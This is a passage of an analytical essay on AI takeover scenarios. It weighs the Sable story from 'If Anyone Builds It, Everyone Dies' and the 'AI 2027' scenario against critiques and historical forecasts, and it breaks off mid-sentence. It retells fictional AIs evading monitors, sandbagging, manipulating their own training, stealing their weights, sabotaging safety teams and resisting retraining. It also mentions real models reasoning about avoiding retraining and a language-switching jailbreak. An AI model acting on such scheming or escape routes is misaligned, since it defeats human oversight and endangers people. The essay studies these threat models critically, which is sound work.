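Yudkowsky and Soares now say that nanotechnology isn't critical to their argument, and the Sable story doesn't use it. A critic who has heard about nanotechnology for years and investigated it in detail may be exasperated to learn that the forecast never depended on it.

A reader of titotal's post compared this to a passenger, Alice, who warns ten times that a ship's boilers will explode and sink it. Bob, a boiler expert, explains why they won't. Alice then says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but the reader thought people should trust her forecast somewhat less. Another reader replied that the real warning was about a saboteur on board. The boilers were one example of what a saboteur might do, so ruling them out made no measurable difference.

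Each is right in some cases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that takeover is either easy, meaning that half of the paths people propose would work, or hard, meaning that only one in twenty would. Someone who thinks these equally likely should lower their credence in "easy" from 50 to 34 per cent when one proposed path fails, to 22 per cent after a second failure and to 4 per cent after five. These drops are much larger than the effect of deleting one path from a long sum, because each failure is also evidence about the paths that nobody has checked.

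The effect almost disappears if people are bad at inventing paths even when takeover is easy. If only one proposed path in ten would work in the easy case, a single failure lowers the credence from 50 to just under 49 per cent. Forecasters who believe in the opaque wall can reasonably say that people are this bad at inventing paths. But if a failed path should make no difference at all, then a successful one shouldn't either, and there was no reason to offer an example.

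The reason for a failure matters more than the number of failures. A flaw in one tool for moving carbon atoms is little evidence about other tools, but a limit set by physics can rule out a whole family of paths. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post, looks for such limits by going through the ways self-copying machines might differ from living cells. For example, a machine made mostly of a rare element would soon run out of it, much as algae often stop growing when they run short of iron.

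Arguments of this kind still depend on correct numbers. In the discussion of titotal's post, a reader estimated that turning 1 per cent of the atmosphere into diamond machines would take thousands of years, even with all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Someone else recalculated and got about 30 years to convert all the carbon dioxide in the air. The original figure for carbon dioxide was also more than a thousand times too high, so sunlight is a much weaker limit than either of them thought.

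Critics also have to show that a path someone actually proposed would not work. Drexler's defenders accuse the chemist Richard Smalley of inventing an unworkable method and refuting that instead. Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by retreating to a vaguer claim. The title of one exchange, *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, suggests replacing the specific technology with a generic one. The generic claim is more likely to be true, but it loses the support of Drexler's calculations, which were the reason for calling nanotechnology a lower bound.

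Showing that a path is blocked matters most when part of the forecast depends on that path. Another reader of titotal's post thought that easy nanotechnology was essential to one version of the story, in which an AI kills everyone with no warning and no sign of preparation. Without it, an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would need chip factories, power stations and the supply chains behind them. It would have to keep people working until it had enough robots to replace them, which would give people time to notice what it was doing.

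## What an illustrative story can and cannot establish

A path becomes a story when a writer puts its steps in order and adds dates, companies and people. The two best-known takeover stories of recent years are the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025. Some readers take them as predictions, others as arguments or propaganda. A story can fail as a prediction and still be useful, so it matters what kind of claim the writer was making.

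### What different kinds of story claim

Unlike a forecaster, someone who tells an illustrative story claims only that its path could happen, and may think the path as a whole has far less than a 1 per cent chance of coming true.

A thought experiment makes no claim about probability. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one and dropping the pair. If heavy things fall faster, the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone, because the light stone holds it back, but also faster, because the pair weighs more. We can see the contradiction without dropping any stones, and it doesn't matter how rarely people tie stones together. A takeover story can't work like this, because its ending depends on facts about computers, laboratories and governments that we can't learn from logic alone.

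Scenario planning grew out of Cold War strategy. Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, used scenarios to work out how a crisis might develop step by step, and what each side could do at each step to stop it or make it worse. Two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war, so he couldn't estimate the odds from past cases. But a planner could still learn from a scenario, for example, that a president would need a direct line to Moscow and didn't have one.

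Pierre Wack took the method into business at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his group gave managers several stories about the oil market, including one in which producing countries held back supply and prices shot up, as they did in late 1973. Wack tried to separate what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain. For example, once heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream within days is already bound to happen. He cared more about changing how managers saw their business than about predicting which story would come true.

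*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, recommends treating AI forecasts in a similar way. It advises governments to prepare for several possible AI futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. This makes sense for modest precautions. But planners can't prepare for everything, so they make rough judgements of probability whether or not they write them down, and those judgements matter more as the precautions get more expensive. A story that is merely plausible is weak grounds for a worldwide halt to AI development.

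Climate scientists also use illustrative stories. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers describe some risks through "storylines", which are physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold, with no probability assigned in advance. Researchers might take a storm that really happened and work out how much rain it would bring in a warmer climate. A city can then check whether its drains would cope, even if nobody knows how often such a storm will come. The physics in a climate model limits how much rain researchers can put in the story, whereas writers of takeover stories have no such model to constrain them.

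| Kind of account | What it claims about probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A stated or implied figure | Events that the figure made unlikely |
| Illustrative story | The path has some chance of happening | A step that couldn't happen |
| Thought experiment | Nothing | A mistake in the reasoning |
| Planning scenario | Likely enough to be worth preparing for | Preparations that would be useless or cost too much |
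| Climate storyline | Nothing in advance | A step that breaks the laws of physics |

### Four jobs for a story

A takeover story can show that a set of steps fits together, expose assumptions that an abstract argument leaves hidden, make an abstract claim vivid, and persuade people. Only the first two bear directly on whether the forecast is true.

Steps that seem plausible separately may conflict in sequence. For example, an AI might plan to kill everyone with a virus and also to keep running in data centres that people maintain. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, according to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the AI Sable holds off killing everyone early because nobody would be left to keep its computers running. A story that passes this sort of check is evidence that some path exists, but not proof, because a reader can easily miss a conflict between steps in a long piece of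 prose.

Writing a story also forces decisions. Someone who says that an AI "would escape" doesn't have to decide whether anybody is watching it, but a storyteller does, and if somebody is, the storyteller has to explain why the watchers fail. Readers can then dispute that explanation and may find it weak, so exposing an assumption can lower their estimate of the outcome's probability as easily as raise it.

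Vividness mostly affects how much attention a danger gets. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end. This is valuable if people have been ignoring a real danger, but vividness draws attention to an imaginary danger just as well.

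A story's persuasiveness is evidence for its claims only if the story would have persuaded fewer people had the claims been false. Most fiction fails this test. For example, knowing that the biology in *Frankenstein* is wrong doesn't make readers enjoy it less.

### The Sable story

Galvanic, the company that makes Sable, isn't especially reckless. It trains Sable not to escape, has a smaller AI watch it, and plans to release only a weaker version to the public. But Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and gets cleverer the more chips it runs on, which the book calls parallel scaling. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists these as new features. Galvanic has Sable work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. If each string of numbers were worth one English word, a person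 would need 14,000 years to think as much.

During those hours, Sable's thinking drifts into a form that Galvanic's alarms don't detect, and it starts planning to escape. It solves some of the problems in a way that will make the next round of training reinforce its new aims. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem when the book came out, but chooses not to in order to avoid attention.

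Copies of the public version then find one another and steal Sable's weights, along with money to rent unmonitored computers. Sable recruits people, including some who think it is their boyfriend, and sabotages rival AI companies. It releases an engineered disease that doesn't kill at once. People need treatments and are short of workers, so they give Sable huge amounts of computing power and let AIs run more and more of the economy. Sable has put off making itself a superintelligence because it couldn't be sure that a smarter successor would share its aims. It solves that problem with the extra computing power, and soon it no longer needs people. Nanotechnology appears only at this late stage, as one of the ways Sable might replace human workers.

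Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they chose the Sable story's setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They began the story as soon as possible because a later date would have meant inventing more technology, with more chances to be wrong, and not because they expect events to start that soon. They also think the real future will be full of odd details that readers would find hard to believe in a story. Someone explaining social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, would first have had to change those people's whole picture of the world. They therefore call the Sable story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

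This seems right. If true accounts of the future often sound far-fetched, a reader who finds Sable far-fetched has learned little about whether it could happen. Nor has a reader who finds it convincing, since the writers left out the oddities to make it believable.

They say the arguments in Part I "ultimately carry the case". On another page, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they add that blocking the routes Sable uses wouldn't change the ending. If governments secured the internet and every laboratory that makes DNA, a superintelligence would find another way in, perhaps by founding a religion or getting robots to build its own laboratory. They also argue that it could use any channel for doing good to do harm.

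That claim is about superintelligence, however, and Sable isn't superintelligent for most of the story. It has to hide, and it needs people to keep the power on. Better security might well stop an AI at that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a stronger AI would follow. That is plausible, but people would have just caught Sable when the stronger AI appeared.

### The quarrel over Sable

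Alexander admired the book but disliked its story. He considered parallel scaling a deus ex machina because it turns a world where many AIs improve gradually into one where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous overnight. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, he wrote, it is their main disagreement with more moderate people, and they should have defended it at greater length. If they don't, he couldn't see why they had included it, except to rig the story's outcome.

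He also thought the plot had too many twists. Each one gives a sceptic another chance to say that it all sounds crazy, and Alexander didn't think the AI would need them, because he expects companies to hand AIs control of the economy simply because it pays. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from around 2005, who had assumed that people would be too careful to connect an AI to the internet or a factory. (Alexander had helped to write "AI 2027", so he was comparing Sable with a story of his own.)

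Collier extended the complaint to the whole book. Fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, matters to both the story and the claim that humanity gets only one try at building a superintelligence safely. Yet the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction. If AIs improve gradually, Collier argued, people will have many chances to learn from their mistakes.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Sable can't improve itself much, and it becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He also doubts that gradual progress would give people more than one try. Experience with spacecraft would help people deflect an asteroid, but if they found it late, they would still have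 only one chance. Similarly, catching a weaker AI that fails to take over might teach people a lot without giving them any practice with one that could succeed.

In an online reply, Clara Collier conceded that "intelligence explosion" had been the wrong term but maintained the main point, that Sable still wakes up one night with a new ability to escape and a plan that works. The book lists clever safeguards that had contained earlier models and then has Sable get past them, which Collier called "a parable, not an argument". Whether a safeguard holds depends on the safeguard and on the AI. Collier would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but this one set out to show that every current plan must fail.

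Another commenter thought Collier had misread the story. The book points out that in 2024 AI models were already reasoning about how to avoid retraining, and that users got around English-language safety training by asking in Portuguese. Sable has the same tendencies and more computing power. The commenter added that real models also gain several new techniques at once, so a large jump from one model to the next is not unusual.

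A story can show that an assumption is unnecessary by reaching the same ending without it. Harms is therefore right to count the Sable story as a case against needing an intelligence explosion, as long as each step is believable. But the story includes a sudden jump in ability that breaks the alarms, so only a version that reached the same ending without the jump could show that the jump is unnecessary.

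80,000 Hours came fairly close to doing this in a 40-minute video for its AI in Context channel. The video's Sable is more like a scaled-up version of current models. It thinks in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one huge mind, and retrains itself directly. Some of these changes were only for simplicity, but 80,000 Hours also wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not need any major breakthroughs. In *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, the presenter says they interviewed Soares for five hours, spoke to people who reacted very differently to the book, and ended up more worried than before.

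The new version meets part of Alexander's objection because it drops parallel scaling, but it creates a difficulty that the book avoided. If Sable thinks in words, people can read its thoughts, so the storyteller has to explain why they don't, or why the words don't reveal Sable's plans. In one ending of "AI 2027", humanity survives because people can read the AI's thoughts.

### How "AI 2027" came about

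Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier studied the conquistadors as precedents for takeover, wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Alexander rewrote their material to make it more readable. The team started from the present and worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

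In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AIs to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and about 50 times as fast. Agent-4's aims aren't the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. The evidence is only circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

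AI 2027 has two endings. Its writers first finished the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and the AIs take over and kill everyone, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from the same starting point, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets the copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in dozens of outside experts, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts them down. Its next AI, Safer-1, is much slower at research but has to think in English, so it can't plot without people noticing.

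The group did not recommend either ending. In July 2026, it recommended an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

"AI 2027" is closer to a forecast than the Sable story is. The AI Futures Project says that its goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was its best guess. In November 2025 it added a note to clarify that 2027 had been the most likely single year for the arrival of human-level AI, but that the writers' median dates were later. The most likely year can be well before the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and the next three years 13, 11 and 9 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still a 52 per cent chance that human-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2030. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors put the story at roughly the 80th percentile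 for how aggressive its predictions were. Many readers probably took the title to mean that the writers expected the story's events in 2027.

Near its branching point, AI 2027 acknowledges that it is guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than people, which is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It still describes a strategy, and says much of the project's value would have been lost if it had just claimed that the AI would "find a way to victory" and ended the story there. Being concrete gave the writers a better sense of what the choices would be. So at least some people who fear takeover agree with Aegeus that a story shouldn't skip the decisive step.

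In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told Patel that the scenario was an attempt to supply the "transitional fossils" by filling in the months between the chatbots of the time and superintelligence. Leaders of AI companies were predicting superintelligence within about five years, which people who used chatbots thought was crazy. Alexander had been thinking about AI for well over a decade, but he said the draft, then a giant spreadsheet, made it much clearer to him why there might be an arms race with China.

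Comparing the scenario's intermediate AIs to fossils slightly overstates their value as evidence. A fossil is evidence because someone found it, whereas Alexander and his colleagues invented Agent-1 to Agent-4. Invented intermediates can show that a big change might happen through smaller ones, which is a good answer to someone who thinks the gap is too wide to cross. They can't show that anything has crossed it, or how quickly anything will.

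### The model behind the date

The case for the dates in AI 2027 comes from research supplements published with the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines one of these supplements and its code, concentrating on the forecast of when AI will be able to do a researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply than people can.

One method uses an AI's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. They gave a weight of about 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that curve,

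time for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite by then, wherever it started. Getting from 15 minutes to a month and a half of work, the lower of the two forecasters' thresholds, takes about 10 doublings, or 29 months. An AI that started at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, would need about 46 doublings but would get there in just under 45 months, less than a year and a half later.

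A Reddit user made the same change in the full simulation, which includes other curves and adjustments. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. As titotal acknowledges, a formula with this property could still be a fair approximation over a short period. But the forecasters would need strong evidence for choosing it, and titotal found their reasons weak. One of them, about companies releasing models sooner after training, supported the opposite conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

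The forecasters preferred another method, which begins by estimating when AIs will reach the top of a benchmark of research tasks. Their write-up fits a curve to past scores, but the simulation instead uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves. titotal originally called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding those dates in one of the write-up's tables. A graph that the team had shared widely also didn't come from the model. To show how weakly the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, with arrival dates from less than a year away to never.

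titotal doesn't object to rough models or to science-fiction stories. The objection is to "stapling" one to the other and presenting the result as rigorous, especially when people then make life decisions because of it.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several corrections and gave titotal a $500 bounty, but still thought there was a serious possibility that AIs could do this coding work by 2027. They also considered their forecast the best available, "unfortunately", and challenged others to produce a better one. By then Lifland had revised the model, and the median date in his preferred version had moved to 2030.

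The critique seriously weakens the forecast's precision, and with it the support for the story's date, but it doesn't show that the events couldn't happen. Most of titotal's own curves reach the coding milestone within ten years. Even a perfect version of this model would only have predicted when AIs would become good at coding. For Agent-4's motives, the committee's decision and the takeover, the reader depends on the writers' judgement and on whatever they learned from the tabletop exercises.

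### Does a chain of steps help critics or disarm them?

Spelling out a chain of events gives critics specific claims to dispute. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* works through the scenario scene by scene. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful by June 2027. The post argues that this would be believable only if the AIs of a few months earlier had raised productivity to at least three times its normal level, rather than one and a half times. The AI Futures Project invited such criticism by asking readers to write their own branch from wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and it planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

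Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used the dates to find a different kind of fault. In *My response to AI 2027*, he pointed out that AI has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 in the scenario, yet by the middle of 2030 nobody has a wearable device that detects infections and makes treatments on the spot. He admitted that such a device wouldn't help against some of the story's weapons, such as killer drones the size of mosquitoes. But he had noticed that the attackers' technology advances quickly while the defenders' hardly improves, which would have been much harder to see in a story without dates.

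Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the story form works against readers by substituting narrative technique for forecasting. The scenario's page opens with graphs and impressive credentials but gives no argument for its claim that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution. Someone involved in writing the scenario answered a similar charge in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, saying that the team had tried hard to make it compelling only if its claims were true. Publishing the supplements and the code fits that aim, because it let titotal find the mistakes. But few of the almost one million people who visited the site in its first few weeks can have read the code.

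So detail helps critics who are willing to check it, and may make readers who aren't less critical. Even careful critics can miss weaknesses if they check only one step at a time. A long chain of steps can be very unlikely even if no single step looks doubtful. Buterin's objection was also about something missing from the story, which critics wouldn't find by testing only the steps it includes. A critic therefore has to estimate the chance of the whole chain as well as its parts, and ask what everyone outside the plot is doing.

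An illustrative story is easier to assess if the writer marks the steps that the ending depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the ending of their story depends on hardly any of its steps, since their fictional AI, Sable, could have taken many other routes. In "AI 2027", whether everyone lives or dies depends on a 6–4 committee vote. The two stories are often taken as support for the same warning, but they differ on how much people's choices would matter once a dangerous AI exists.

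The hopeful ending is also much like the equally detailed story with a good outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares invited sceptics to write. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms praised the scenario highly but called the race ending the only realistic one, and wrote that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". For the slowdown to work, researchers have to make real progress on controlling AI within a few months of deciding to be careful, and an AI's written thoughts have to keep revealing what it is up to. Researchers can investigate both conditions now, using AIs too weak to take over.

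## Stories compared with the events that followed

Nobody can check the ending of a takeover story yet, but some detailed stories about other unprecedented events can be compared with what later happened. A story can be right about the outcome and wrong about the path or the date, so it makes sense to score the three separately. In an 1865 novel, for example, Jules Verne sent three men toward the Moon from Florida. The Apollo missions also sent crews of three from Florida, but with rockets instead of the cannon Verne imagined.

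### Wells and the atomic bomb

H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914, three decades before anyone built an atomic bomb. He had read the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular book on radium, which explained that heavy atoms contain enormous energy and release it very slowly as they decay. In the novel, a scientist learns to speed up the decay in 1933, atomic engines go on sale in 1953, and a world war breaks out in 1956. Airmen drop "atomic bombs" on the great cities by hand, and the survivors set up a world government.

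Wells was right that people would release atomic energy on purpose and drop atomic bombs on cities from aeroplanes, but he was wrong about how the bombs would work. His bombs contain an invented element, Carolinum, which keeps exploding for weeks and loses half its strength every 17 days. In a real bomb, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei, and the whole reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. Wells could not have described this, because nobody discovered the neutron until 1932. He also expected atomic engines before bombs, but the bombs came first. He dated the bombs 11 years too late. His date for atomic power was only a year early, since the Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid in 1954.

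How accurate his ending was depends on how much of it is counted. He correctly predicted that people would build atomic bombs and use them on cities. He also predicted that atomic war would destroy most of the great cities and that the survivors would abolish war, which has not happened so far.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was irritated. By his own account, he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he realized that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

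Rutherford had a good argument against the path to atomic power that he knew. Physicists were breaking up nuclei by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to rule out atomic power because that path failed. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they do protons, and a colleague in Rutherford's laboratory had discovered them the year before.

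Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932. He later said that it impressed him greatly, but that he took it as fiction and didn't start wondering whether such things could happen. So he learned from the novel what a chain reaction would mean, but didn't get the idea of one from it. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, explaining that he knew the consequences because he had read Wells. He still didn't know which element would work. He tried several wrong ones and had almost given up when he heard, in January 1939, that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

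This is about the best result a writer of illustrative stories can hope for. Wells's mechanism was useless, but a reader who later found the real one understood the stakes earlier than most governments did. A critic who refuted Carolinum in 1914 would have been right, but would have learned very little about whether atomic bombs were possible. However, Wells had more to go on than imagination, because scientists had already measured the energy coming out of radium. They knew the energy was there and lacked only a way to release it.

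Some experts still doubted that the atomic bomb would work when it was nearly finished. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, who spoke as "an expert in explosives" when he assured President Truman that it would never work. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but his experience was with chemical explosives, which work very differently from nuclear ones. As in his case, experience with one kind of thing can make someone overconfident about another that shares its name.

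People quote Rutherford and Leahy because they were wrong. Several inventors claimed to have built death rays in the 1920s and 1930s, and hardly anyone remembers the experts who said, correctly, that the machines wouldn't work.

### Two disaster exercises

Emergency planners also write stories about disasters, and officials then practice responding to them. In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge for an exercise in which a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

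| | Hurricane Pam (exercise) | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at landfall | Category 3 | Category 3 |
| How the water got in | Over the tops of the levees | Mostly through levees and floodwalls that broke |
| Depth of water in the city | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | Nearly 800,000 | About 880,000 |
| Deaths | More than 60,000 | Fewer than 2,000 |

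The planners got the outcome right in most respects but overestimated the deaths more than thirtyfold, largely because far more people left the city beforehand than they had assumed. They also missed part of the path to that outcome, in which several floodwalls gave way before the water reached the top. Better evacuation plans could not have prevented that engineering failure.

Rescuers in Katrina followed the exercise's plan to take people by boat to the nearest high ground and move them on from there. The exercise had also identified the problem of getting people without cars out of the city, but the plan for doing so was unfinished when the storm came. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had put off a follow-up meeting because it lacked about $15,000 for travel. Thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre.

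A flood in New Orleans was much easier to foresee than an atomic bomb or a superintelligence, because Hurricane Betsy had flooded part of the city in 1965 and engineers had computer models of storm surges.

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In its story, tourists catch a new strain of influenza in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. About 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. COVID-19 appeared in China a few months after the exercise ended. It killed roughly 350,000 Americans in 2020 and more than 1.1 million by the spring of 2023.

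The match in death tolls is less impressive than it looks, because the organisers weren't trying to predict the number. They chose a pandemic bad enough to overwhelm hospitals because a mild one would have been a poor test. They were wrong about the virus, which mattered because officials facing influenza would have had existing tests, some antiviral drugs and a long-established way of making vaccines, none of which they had for the coronavirus in early 2020. The exercise did much better at anticipating problems with the response. Participants couldn't agree which federal agency was in charge, states didn't know how to ask for supplies, and the country couldn't make enough masks and other protective equipment, all of which happened again in 2020.

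Hardly anyone acted on these findings. The department had a draft report by October 2019 but did not make it public, and a few months was too little time to build mask factories anyway. The useful finding from each exercise was a weakness in the defences that would have mattered in many different disasters.

### A story about 2026 written in 2021

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a shorter scenario than "AI 2027". He built the story one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, and used the same method for the later scenario. He often included events that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of more plausible ones, and he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

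Kokotajlo's story diverged from events less than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. In the story, companies turn text-predicting models into chatbots, and hype builds through 2023. By 2025 developers have lost interest in making models bigger and instead run them for longer, in groups that check one another's work. AI assistants that can do real jobs arrive in 2026. Safety researchers set up situations that tempt AIs into treachery, get confusing results and argue about them. Collier, who had called the Sable story a parable, went through Kokotajlo's story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) and found it "frighteningly accurate".

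Kokotajlo also got several things wrong. He expected AI propaganda to transform politics and split the internet into separate territories, including one in which Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. In his story, Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election and new factories end the chip shortage that year. In reality, most of the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. One reader who graded the claims about 2022 to 2024 counted just over half as completely correct, and thought the technical claims had generally done better than those about society.

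Kokotajlo also got one important outcome right, the arrival of AI assistants, but was wrong about how developers would train them. In his story, assistants come from training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Developers actually trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because processing video is expensive and a chatbot that plays games with its users wouldn't bring in much extra money. He had the right year for assistants, but the United States restricted chip exports to China two years earlier than in the story, and an AI that was good at Diplomacy appeared three years earlier.

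OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published the story, so at least one company thought his forecasting skill was useful. He challenged anyone who held the story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed one that they had written in 2021. The challenge is fair, but with no comparable stories it is hard to tell skill from luck, and he told Collier he had been lucky with the exact years. The story is good evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee several years of AI development, but it stops before any AI takes over, so it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

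### Grading "AI 2027"

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) is the first grading of "AI 2027" by its own writers. It estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and judges most of the rest to be on pace. "AI 2027" predicted that the best AI would score 85 per cent on a standard test of fixing software by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the real lead among the top American companies was at most two months.

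The 65 per cent figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate, so they grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. They also acknowledged that one passage, about how companies train their AIs, was already true when they published it.

The scenario's lowest mark was for how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives everything later in the scenario. This speedup had increased at 17 per cent of the predicted pace. In the comments at the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that this was mostly because the writers had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. He said it had since risen about as fast as they expected.

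*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review of the scenario, found in the autumn of 2025 that reality was only about a month behind. But the scenario was six months old by then, so a month was a sixth of the time that had passed. The reviewer also pointed out that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project, revisited the scenario a year later. Its founder's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes an "unnerving number of parallels". In the scenario, the Pentagon begins contracting directly with the leading AI company, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The scenario also has the government remove AI safety sympathisers from the company. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to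 drop some of its limits on how the military could use its models, and a judge later blocked the decision. This is only a loose match, because the company and the government work closely together in the story, whereas Anthropic and the government were fighting in court. The update acknowledges that a story is hard to evaluate, since nobody can count how many of its details were right. FutureSearch's own forecast for AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding moved by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

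The choice of which event in the story to compare with a real one can even determine whether a prediction looks early or late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that came from general training in programming and reasoning. FutureSearch compared it with a sentence about the fictional Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker in late 2025. By that comparison, the prediction was about four months early. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) compared the same model with Agent-2, which appears in early 2027, and concluded that reality had run about a year ahead of the story. It used this as the main example of a wider pattern, in which the risks arrive before the abilities that were supposed to produce them.

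The tracker lists 27 of its 53 predictions (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 of those were confirmed. Another nine were too early to test, and 13 were "emerging", a vague label.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, regraded the scenario in August and estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted. The scenario's "China Wakes Up" section was largely wrong, since the Chinese government didn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects. The biggest error concerned public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they thought AI was plainly a bigger topic than a year before. A reader trusted the survey over their impression, replying that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it.

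Kokotajlo's forecasts changed considerably during the year. In the table, the first milestone is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The last row uses a harder milestone, an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers.

| When | Reality compared with the scenario | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
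| January–February 2026 | About 65 per cent of the pace | Automated coding in late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Not graded | Automated coding in mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90 per cent of the pace | Automated coding in November 2027 (median) |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead, on AI's speeding up of AI progress | AI that replaces the best researchers, probably in 2027 |

AI Futures Project reported the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported the November change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect the harder milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

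Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. The AI-driven part is then

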